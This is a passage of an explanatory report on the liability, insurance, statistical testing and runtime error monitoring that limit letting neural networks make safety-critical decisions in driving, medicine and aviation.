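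Large punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating victims, make L far larger for the company than the harm alone would. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was looking for a dropped phone. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

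Other legal systems do more to settle in advance who pays. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A new European Union directive treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Such rules can raise a maker's costs, but they also reduce uncertainty about who will pay.

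Insurance could turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular premium, which would remove much of the bankruptcy problem. Some insurers have instead moved to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once.

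Other insurers have begun to sell cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the outset. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade said it would charge about half as much for miles that a Tesla drives with its Full Self-Driving software under the driver's supervision. Both offers depend on measurements of how the system has performed. They are too new for anyone to know whether the prices are right, and neither covers a network that diagnoses patients without human supervision.

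### The reasons firms give

Businesses without AI seldom mention any of this. The Census Bureau's supplement to its regular survey asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not, and let them choose several reasons. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for North Carolina, where the adoption rate is close to the national one.

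| Reason | Share of North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | about 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | about 22% |
| Privacy or security concerns | about 22% |
| Cost | about 7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | about 6% |

A lack of business need probably explains much of the difference between sectors such as construction and consulting. Some owners who chose "not applicable" may have meant that AI was too unreliable for their work, but a roofing company has simpler reasons not to use it. The sample is large but self-selected. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that about 117,000 firms took part nationally, around 10% of those contacted.

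The Census question also misses the main pattern in health care and finance. A hospital that uses AI to draft notes but not to diagnose patients already counts as an AI user, so the question doesn't capture why it is reluctant to go further. Surveys of health care organizations come closer to explaining this reluctance. Poon, Lemak and colleagues found that 77% of the 43 health systems they surveyed considered immature tools a barrier, against 47% for financial concerns and 40% for uncertain regulation. "Immature" could mean slow or awkward to use as well as inaccurate. *Workflow disruption biggest barrier to AI adoption, survey finds*, from the nurse leaders' association AONL, reports that 59% of health care respondents to a late-2025 McKinsey survey named workflow disruption as their top concern.

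Kristina McElheran, who studies how businesses adopt technology, attributes much of the delay to inertia and adjustment costs, MIT Sloan reports. Changing one part of a system forces the rest to change. The same was true of word processors, which suggests that much of the delay would remain even if networks never made a mistake. Small firms interviewed by the San Francisco Fed described similar problems, including too little staff time for training and system upgrades, though some had rejected AI because they doubted its accuracy.

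The way hospitals are paid also discourages adoption. An American insurer usually pays a hospital the same amount for a scan whether or not software helped to read it. The hospital therefore pays for the software itself, while most of the benefit of an earlier diagnosis goes to the patient.

Some of these explanations partly depend on how much harm an error can do. Hospitals require staff to check a network's output because a mistake could be serious, and the checks take time and interrupt the workflow. If a radiologist spends half the usual reading time checking the network's reading of a scan, the saving falls from $20 to $10. Privacy rules and incompatible record systems keep medical data scattered, but the risk of harm also limits how hospitals can gather data. An advertiser can gather it by showing people bad advertisements, but a hospital can't let a network miss tumors to see what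 happens.

Note-taking tools need access to medical records and capture private conversations, which creates serious integration and privacy problems. They still spread faster than diagnostic tools, so the main remaining explanations are that they save physicians time and that their errors do less harm. In British finance, few firms let agents make payments or trades. A lack of need can hardly explain this, because payments and trades are the firms' ordinary business.

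The cost of an error therefore seems to explain little of the difference in adoption between sectors, but much of the gap between using neural networks for advice and letting them make decisions. Nobody has measured how much of that gap comes from actual harm and how much from blame, lawsuits and the difficulty of proving a low error rate. A good test would compare similar hospitals using the same diagnostic tool under different liability rules.

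## Why can testing alone not show that a network is safe enough?

Before a hospital or carmaker lets a network decide alone, it needs to know how often the network fails. Ordinary testing can measure the rate of common failures, but it takes far too long for rare ones. The National Academies committee compared a target of one error in a billion with 97% accuracy, a figure from a 2019 paper on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare classifiers. Newer networks may do better, but a network with that accuracy would have to make errors 30 million times less often to reach the target.

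The two figures also measure different things. ImageNet accuracy is measured per picture, while safety engineers usually count failures of a whole system per hour of operation. Suppose a car's camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour. At a 3% error rate, the network would misclassify 1,080 of them every hour. If the car may fail only once in a billion hours, the network can make at most one disastrous error in 36 trillion pictures.

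Most misread pictures do no harm. If a car misses a pedestrian in one picture, it takes another picture a tenth of a second later, and its radar may detect her anyway. But if the network wasn't trained on pictures of people in wheelchairs, it may miss someone in a wheelchair in every picture. The error rate per picture doesn't determine how often the car will fail, so someone has to measure the failures of the complete system.

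### Where one in a billion comes from

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a safety target from aviation, which requires civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An airliner also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

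Other uses can tolerate more failures. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Human drivers also fall far short of the aviation standard. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2025. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.6 million hours, roughly 275 times the rate the aviation target allows.

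### The rule of three

The best result a test can have is no failures at all. Even then, the true failure rate may not be zero, because the test may simply have been too short. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A high failure rate would make a long clean run unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about

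3 / n

According to statisticians' rule of three, a network that makes no errors on 1,000 scans probably has an error rate below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. The hypothetical radiology network in the previous section would break even at 1 error in 10,000 scans if humans made no errors. To show that it met this standard, the hospital would need 30,000 scans without an error.

A good network would often fail such a test. If its true error rate were 1 in 20,000, half the break-even rate, it would have a 22% chance of reading 30,000 scans without a mistake. The hospital could allow one error, but the upper limit would then rise to about 4.7 / n, so the test would need 47,000 scans.

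Under the rule, showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years, or 1,000 units for 340 years. This assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and are independent, so ten pictures of the same pedestrian don't count as ten trials.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, looked for a way around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it first failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but developers can rarely afford to test more than ten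 copies of this kind of equipment.

Another approach is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

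Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing a program and fixing its bugs has diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so programmers fix those first. The remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so fixing each one improves the program less. In a military-style command and control system they examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

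Butler and Finelli found that systems that rarely have to decide can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and testers could run one every tenth of a second, they could expect to test it in 16 days. A network that reads stored scans is partly like this, since it can go through an archive far faster than patients arrive. But testers would run about 14 million cases in those 16 days, and someone has to know the right answer to each. For a suspected tumor, finding the answer may take a biopsy or years of follow-up.

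Developers also have evidence from outside the test, such as their experience with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new observations, to work out how much such evidence helps. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to have seen it run for a billion hours without failure. Anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then claims it will last a million must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

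A good record justifies only part of that belief. If all n of a developer's earlier systems were successful, and nothing else is relevant, the chance that the next one will be successful is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten safe systems in a row, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

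### How many miles a driverless car needs

Roads are a more promising place to test, because the human standard is lower and cars cover many miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated for the RAND Corporation how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. They used American accident rates from 2013, including 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

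| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, a rate no higher than that of human drivers | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. The distance in the second row is much longer because an estimate within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, however safe the cars are. The third row assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. To detect a 5% reduction in deaths, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

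A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them. The required distance has also grown because human drivers and their cars have become safer. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimated the American rate at about 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2026 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026). At that rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 303 million miles without a death.

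Those calculations imply that small improvements are hard to demonstrate before launch. Large improvements take far fewer miles to detect, and a company that already carries passengers can collect miles much faster than one with only a test fleet.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's robotaxis are the largest test of this kind so far. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets:

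| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human rates come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than expected, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind it.

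Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American car insurers, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated cars met that standard.

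Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The study depends on the researchers' judgment about what people report, but this matters less for injuries than for minor damage. Because it covers some of the same crashes as Waymo's analysis, it is more useful as a check on the method than as additional evidence.

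The IIHS result for Austin shows how unreliable a small sample can be. Waymo's crash rate there was 4% higher than that of human drivers, while in Phoenix it was 76% lower. Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles from Austin. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at their average rate, so one crash more or less would have changed the result by roughly half. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, and it reported an injury crash rate 84% lower than the human one. The early result was probably noise, though the two studies measured different kinds of crash.

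### Objections to the comparison

Many minor crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may differ from city to city. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the other two rates in its table for underreporting.

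A more serious objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many drive old cars. Critics cited by Infobae, an Argentine news site, argue that the figures mostly reflect the value of modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 90% lower than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% lower than for all cars. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

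The French technology site Clubic notes that Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, when there is no one inside to injure. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, small incidents and embarrassing traffic jams, Infobae reports. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that in June 2025 it refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes. It still publishes the minor crashes in files that anyone can download. Severe crashes are the right priority for judging safety, but a robotaxi that blocks a street may never appear in a table of injuries.

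Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates only because it chooses to publish its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other operator. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

### Injuries and deaths

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo has driven well over the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to detect a 20% improvement, and it reports an improvement four times as large. None of the objections seems to explain more than a small part of that improvement. Even for crashes causing serious injury or death, the company's figures imply about three where human drivers would have had 58.

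Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, and it doesn't report them separately. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had had no deaths in that distance, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, the same as the national rate. A single death would raise the limit to about 1.75.

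Deaths can also be hard to classify. Infobae describes a Dallas case in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then struck a Waymo robotaxi. A count that ignores fault would include this death, even though the robotaxi may have been unable to prevent it.

Showing that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than the national average may take years rather than centuries. If they reduced deaths by 80%, as they appear to have done for injuries, 570 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing this. Waymo added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 570 million around the end of 2027. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has little or no comparable record. There is also some indirect evidence from a simulation in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler,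 Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the test itself, and a simulation can only include dangers that its designers know how to model.

### Why old evidence loses value

A long record helps most if the system stays the same, but developers often change their software. Waymo combines miles from many software versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each version. Recent versions contribute more of the miles because the fleet has grown, but an update released today has no miles of its own.

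Most updates probably make the cars safer, as intended, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a faulty fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount. Testing can rule this out only if the new version runs for a long time. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every three months and each version drove 50 million miles. Even if a version caused no deaths, the rule of three could show only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. But injury crashes are common enough to monitor in that time. At present rates, Waymo would have about 34 in 50 million miles, compared with 190 for human drivers, so a sharp increase would be visible.

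Using a network in a new place raises a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and engineers have no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities, but its comparison covers only five, none of which has much snow.

TechSpot reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even a billion more miles of surface-street driving might not have revealed the fault.

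Distribution shift can also occur when the software and the city stay the same, for example when new kinds of scooter appear or a road authority changes its signs. The National Academies committee notes that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs assume that the training data varied in all the ways that matter, which developers cannot check before deploying the system.

### Proof instead of testing

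Formal verification avoids the need for billions of trials because a mathematician or a computer program proves that software will behave correctly for every input in a given range. For instance, engineers can use it to show that two processes will never block each other. Johnson and Butler stress in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design a system with proof in mind.

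A proof requires an exact statement of what the software should do. For a braking controller, that might be a formula relating speed, distance and brake pressure. Nobody can write a similar formula for deciding whether an image shows a pedestrian, so developers train networks on examples instead. According to the National Academies committee, the training examples are the network's specification. These examples cover only a tiny fraction of the images the network could receive.

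Researchers can prove narrower properties. For example, they might prove that no small change in pixel brightness will make a network misread a particular picture of a stop sign. Such a proof helps against some forms of tampering, but it doesn't cover a stop sign behind a branch, or a picture that the network misread even before any change.

Even these proofs become difficult for large networks. In many designs, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero, depending on what it receives. In the worst case, a proof has to cover every combination of active and inactive units, and 300 units have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs can rule out most combinations in groups. But the National Academies committee, which reviewed research up to the end of 2024, found that the methods still did not scale well enough.

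Another obstacle besides size is that a proof applies to a mathematical description of a product and its surroundings. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, the proof can be correct even if that description is wrong. For example, a proof about a car's response to camera images does little to show how the car will behave when mud covers the camera.

The National Academies committee therefore wants engineers to design systems that can meet a safety target even when the network inside them cannot. Engineers can add other sensors, though separate channels may fail on the same difficult cases. They can also test whether the network's uncertainty estimates are good enough to flag probable errors. The network itself would then no longer need to be right 999,999,999 times in a billion, but testers would still have to measure how often the combined system fails.

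## How can a system detect that a network is probably wrong?

A detector has to assess an answer without access to the correct one. It calculates a number, such as the network's confidence, and flags the answer when that number crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance. Researchers have proposed dozens of such numbers, and each misses some kinds of error.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes three ways a network built to read traffic signs in Europe can fail. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, the conditions engineers designed and tested it for. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may fail to learn it if only a few training images show it. The network may also fail to learn other signs because its developers chose poor training settings. A detector that looks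 for unfamiliar inputs has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign, but not a sign that resembles the training images and that the network never learned to read.

### The highest output

Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the raw scores for the possible classes into percentages that add up to 100. It is the check reader's confidence formula, with e^(score) in place of e^(−penalty). In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the highest of these percentages to detect errors, so that the system rejects a case when that percentage is low. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already calculated the percentage. The method works well for inputs near the border between two classes, where the scores are close together.

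It can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an invented network sorts objects on the road into cars and pedestrians by their width alone. The score for "car" is 4 times the width in meters, and the score for "pedestrian" is always 4.8. A car 1.8 meters wide scores 7.2, so the confidence in "car" is

e^7.2 / (e^7.2 + e^4.8) ≈ 92%

A fallen tree 4 meters wide scores 16, and the confidence in "car" rises to 99.999%. The network has no class for trees, and the softmax only compares the scores of the classes it has. The tree gets a higher confidence than a real car because it is much further from the border. A system that rejected every prediction with a confidence below 95% would reject the car and accept the tree.

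### Temperature scaling

Even on familiar inputs, a network's confidence percentages often don't match how often it is right. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of detectors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that the softmax only rescales scores and often produces overconfident answers. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by the same number, T, before the softmax. Developers choose the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on labeled examples kept out of training.

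If the invented network were right only 77% of the time when its confidence was 92%, a T of 2 would fix this by lowering its confidence for the ordinary car to 77%. Its confidence for the tree would fall only to 99.6%. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so a system that rejects the least confident tenth of its cases would reject the same ones as before. With more classes the order can change, but the main benefit is still a more accurate estimate of the chance of error.

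The National Academies committee points out that this kind of calibration needs little data, because it adjusts only one or two numbers. A car can even recalibrate while driving, since its sensors show within seconds where a pedestrian actually went. Conformal prediction, a related method, produces a set of possible labels that has a stated chance, such as 99%, of including the right one. A large set indicates uncertainty. Both methods need calibration examples that resemble the cases the network will encounter in use, so if the examples contain only cars and pedestrians, neither method offers much protection when the network encounters a tree.

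### Disagreement among several networks

Developers can also train several networks for the same task and compare their answers. If the networks start from different random settings or have different designs, they tend to agree on cases where the training data determines the answer and disagree on the others. Five networks need about five times as much computing power as one, which may be too much for a vehicle that has to react quickly.

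Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. If the answers vary a lot, the result is doubtful. This requires less training and storage than using several networks, but the repeated runs still take time.

Neither method catches errors that all the networks share. Suppose three versions of the invented network put the border between pedestrians and cars at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 meters. They disagree about an object 1.25 meters wide, but all three wrongly classify the tree as a car. Ferreira and colleagues write that a good ensemble, or group of networks, needs many accurate, independent members. Networks trained on the same pictures are unlikely to be fully independent.

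### Novelty detection

A novelty detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. The simplest detectors for images measure properties of the picture itself, such as brightness, and flag values that were rare in training. They can detect a faulty camera or bad weather, but not a new kind of object in good light.

A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training pictures and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar pictures poorly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. But the autoencoder may learn different features from those the main network uses, and then it can flag harmless differences and miss important ones.

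Many detectors therefore use the main network's own features, the numbers that its inner layers calculate from each picture. Engineers record these features for the training pictures of each class. The detector then calculates how far a new picture's features are from those of the nearest class. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the features normally vary. If the cars in the training data averaged 1.8 meters wide, with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, the fallen tree would be 22 standard deviations away. The detector would raise an alarm even though the softmax confidence was 99.999%.

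A simpler version stores only the smallest and largest value of each feature and flags anything outside those ranges. With both versions, engineers have to decide which layers to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no reliable guidelines for doing so. Novelty detectors also raise false alarms. For example, one could flag a car 2.2 meters wide because its width is four standard deviations from the average, even though the invented network classifies it correctly.

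### A second model that predicts failure

Another approach is to train a model on the network's past successes and failures. ConfidNet, which Charles Corbière and colleagues published in 2019, adds an extension to a classifier. For each training picture, developers know the right class and how much confidence the classifier gave that class. The extension learns to estimate this confidence from the classifier's features, so a low estimate for a new picture suggests an error. Other researchers have trained models to predict when a human driver will take over from a self-driving car, using recordings from before past takeovers.

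Such a model could pick up any pattern that precedes errors, but it needs enough errors to learn from. One network used in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Errors of a kind that never occurred in training are even harder to predict. Some developers instead train one network both to answer and to reject, but changing the monitor then means retraining the whole network.

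### Checks against time, physics and other sensors

Engineers can also check a network's output against what they know about the physical world. A pedestrian can't vanish from one video frame and reappear in the next, so a detection that flickers is probably wrong. An object's size in the picture should also fit its position. These checks need little computing power, but experts have to design them for each application. They also miss errors that stay the same over time, such as when a network misses a person in a wheelchair in every frame.

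Another sensor can help detect such errors. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may show a solid object where the camera network has found an empty road. A second camera can also reveal an object that the network missed in the first camera's picture. Ferreira and colleagues consider comparisons between sensors very powerful for tasks involving shape and position, but of little use for purely semantic ones. Lidar can show that something 4 meters wide is blocking the road, but distance measurements alone can't show whether it is a tree or a trailer. The extra sensor also adds to the price of every vehicle.

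### Simple scores against elaborate ones

Engineers choosing a detector need to know which ones catch the most errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the highest softmax output with twelve alternatives, including Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet and the Mahalanobis distance. They tested the detectors on six collections of pictures, ranging from house numbers to wildlife and tissue samples. Some test pictures resembled the training data, while others had blur or noise, came from new places or showed categories the network had never learned.

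Jaeger and colleagues scored each method by its error rate on accepted cases, averaged over all possible thresholds. A method also scores better on this measure if it makes the classifier itself more accurate. The table shows some results for a vision transformer, a large network trained first on ImageNet and then on each task.

| Test pictures | Highest output | Monte Carlo dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
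|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, similar to training | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known everyday objects | 7.0% | 7.6% | 15.8% |
| Wildlife, similar to training | 8.6% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 6.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
| Everyday objects mixed with new categories | 23.8% | 24.0% | 21.9% |

The highest output, either from a single run or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best in every test without new categories. The Mahalanobis distance, which was designed for new categories, did better in some tests that included them. Adding dropout made the results for the new hospital almost five times worse, so a hospital can't assume that a more elaborate method is harmless.

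On a smaller network, ConfidNet did slightly better than the highest output on tissue from a new hospital (13.2% against 14.3%) but much worse on familiar wildlife (14.3% against 6.2%). Its developers had reported that it separated right answers from wrong ones better than dropout on two standard collections. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so it let fewer errors through.

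They also found a flaw that may have made the simple method look worse in earlier studies. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, which rounds very high confidences to exactly 100%, so they can't be ranked. For the transformer on one collection of small photographs, switching to 64 bits raised the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one from 86% to 95%, without any new method.

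No detector is likely to be best everywhere. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for comparing detectors, applied them to a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their ranking depended on whether the unfamiliar pictures had added noise, higher contrast, inverted colors or a rotation, or came from a different set of characters. Engineers therefore have to test detectors on the kinds of change their system will face.

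A newer method, CANARY, may improve on the highest output more consistently. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) argues that many earlier detectors add little because they measure how well the classes are separated, which the softmax confidence already reflects. CANARY instead looks at the part of a picture's features that has little effect on the confidence, and checks whether that part is typical of the class the network chose. Combined with the highest output, it matched or improved on that output alone in 382 of 385 tests with five networks, with the largest gains on naturally unusual photographs. The count includes ties and comes from the method's developers, so it is better evidence that CANARY rarely does harm than that it catches many more errors.

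### Errors caught and novel inputs found

Many studies test a detector by how well it separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that studies should instead measure how many of the network's errors the detector catches, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. They also made pictures brighter in steps to show that "unfamiliar" is a vague term. A network that classified 94% of the original pictures correctly got 80% right at the first step, 55% at the second and 38% at the third. There is no clear step at which the pictures became unfamiliar, but researchers who have the labels can count the errors at every step.

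To find out how much this matters, they used their knowledge of where each picture came from to simulate a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every picture from outside the original collection and no others. They tested it on three collections, each with nine kinds of unfamiliar input: three with new categories, three with changes such as blur, and three with small alterations designed to cause errors. With two networks, this made 54 tests. Even for new categories, where every answer is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. For the other kinds of input, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

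A detector that flags only unfamiliar inputs would probably miss a much larger share of errors in ordinary use, where such inputs are rare, than in a test where they are common. Suppose a network makes errors on 5% of pictures of familiar objects and on every picture of a new object. In a test with equal numbers of each, a detector that flags all the new objects and nothing else catches about 95% of the errors. If only 1 picture in 100 shows a new object, the same detector catches about 17%, because most of the errors are then on familiar objects.

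Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. The box method caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar pictures. When they left misclassified training pictures out when drawing the boxes, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

Novelty is also an unreliable sign of error in robots. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested detectors on networks that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Novelty detectors' results varied widely between groups of tasks, perhaps because a robot can succeed in a scene that looks unlike its training data. The best method, which measures uncertainty by applying small perturbations, gave a failed attempt a higher alarm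 score than a successful one 87% of the time on average. Comparing repeated samples of the robot's actions scored 81% but detected failures earlier. When the researchers moved objects to new positions, even the best method scored only 64%, where random guessing would score 50%.

### Three monitors on a runway

Engineers often combine detectors because each misses different errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) combined three monitors for a network that locates the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first used the aircraft's position and angle to check that it was inside the operating domain. The second checked four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of visible edges, and the third applied the box method to the network's last layer. The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures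 of 79 runways that were not in the training set.

In the table below, the three middle columns are shares of all pictures, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
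| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted pictures, compared with 20.2% of all pictures without any monitor.

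The monitors were deliberately simple, and the network was small. The test was also strict, counting a detection as an error unless the predicted box closely overlapped the true one. More sophisticated monitors would probably do better, but Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors still reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

They then tested the second and third monitors on pictures with added noise, blur, fog or brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the pictures. The monitor that checked image properties caught all of these errors by rejecting every picture, while the one that used the network's features caught only about 1 error in 17. Noise disturbs the network's features as well as its answer, which is a good reason to keep some checks independent of the network, even if Guérin and colleagues are right about how to score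 them. The independent monitor was too cautious in heavy fog, where it rejected 95% of the pictures although the network was right about 71% of them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the independent monitor caught fewer than 1 error in 6.

### Features that a network never learned

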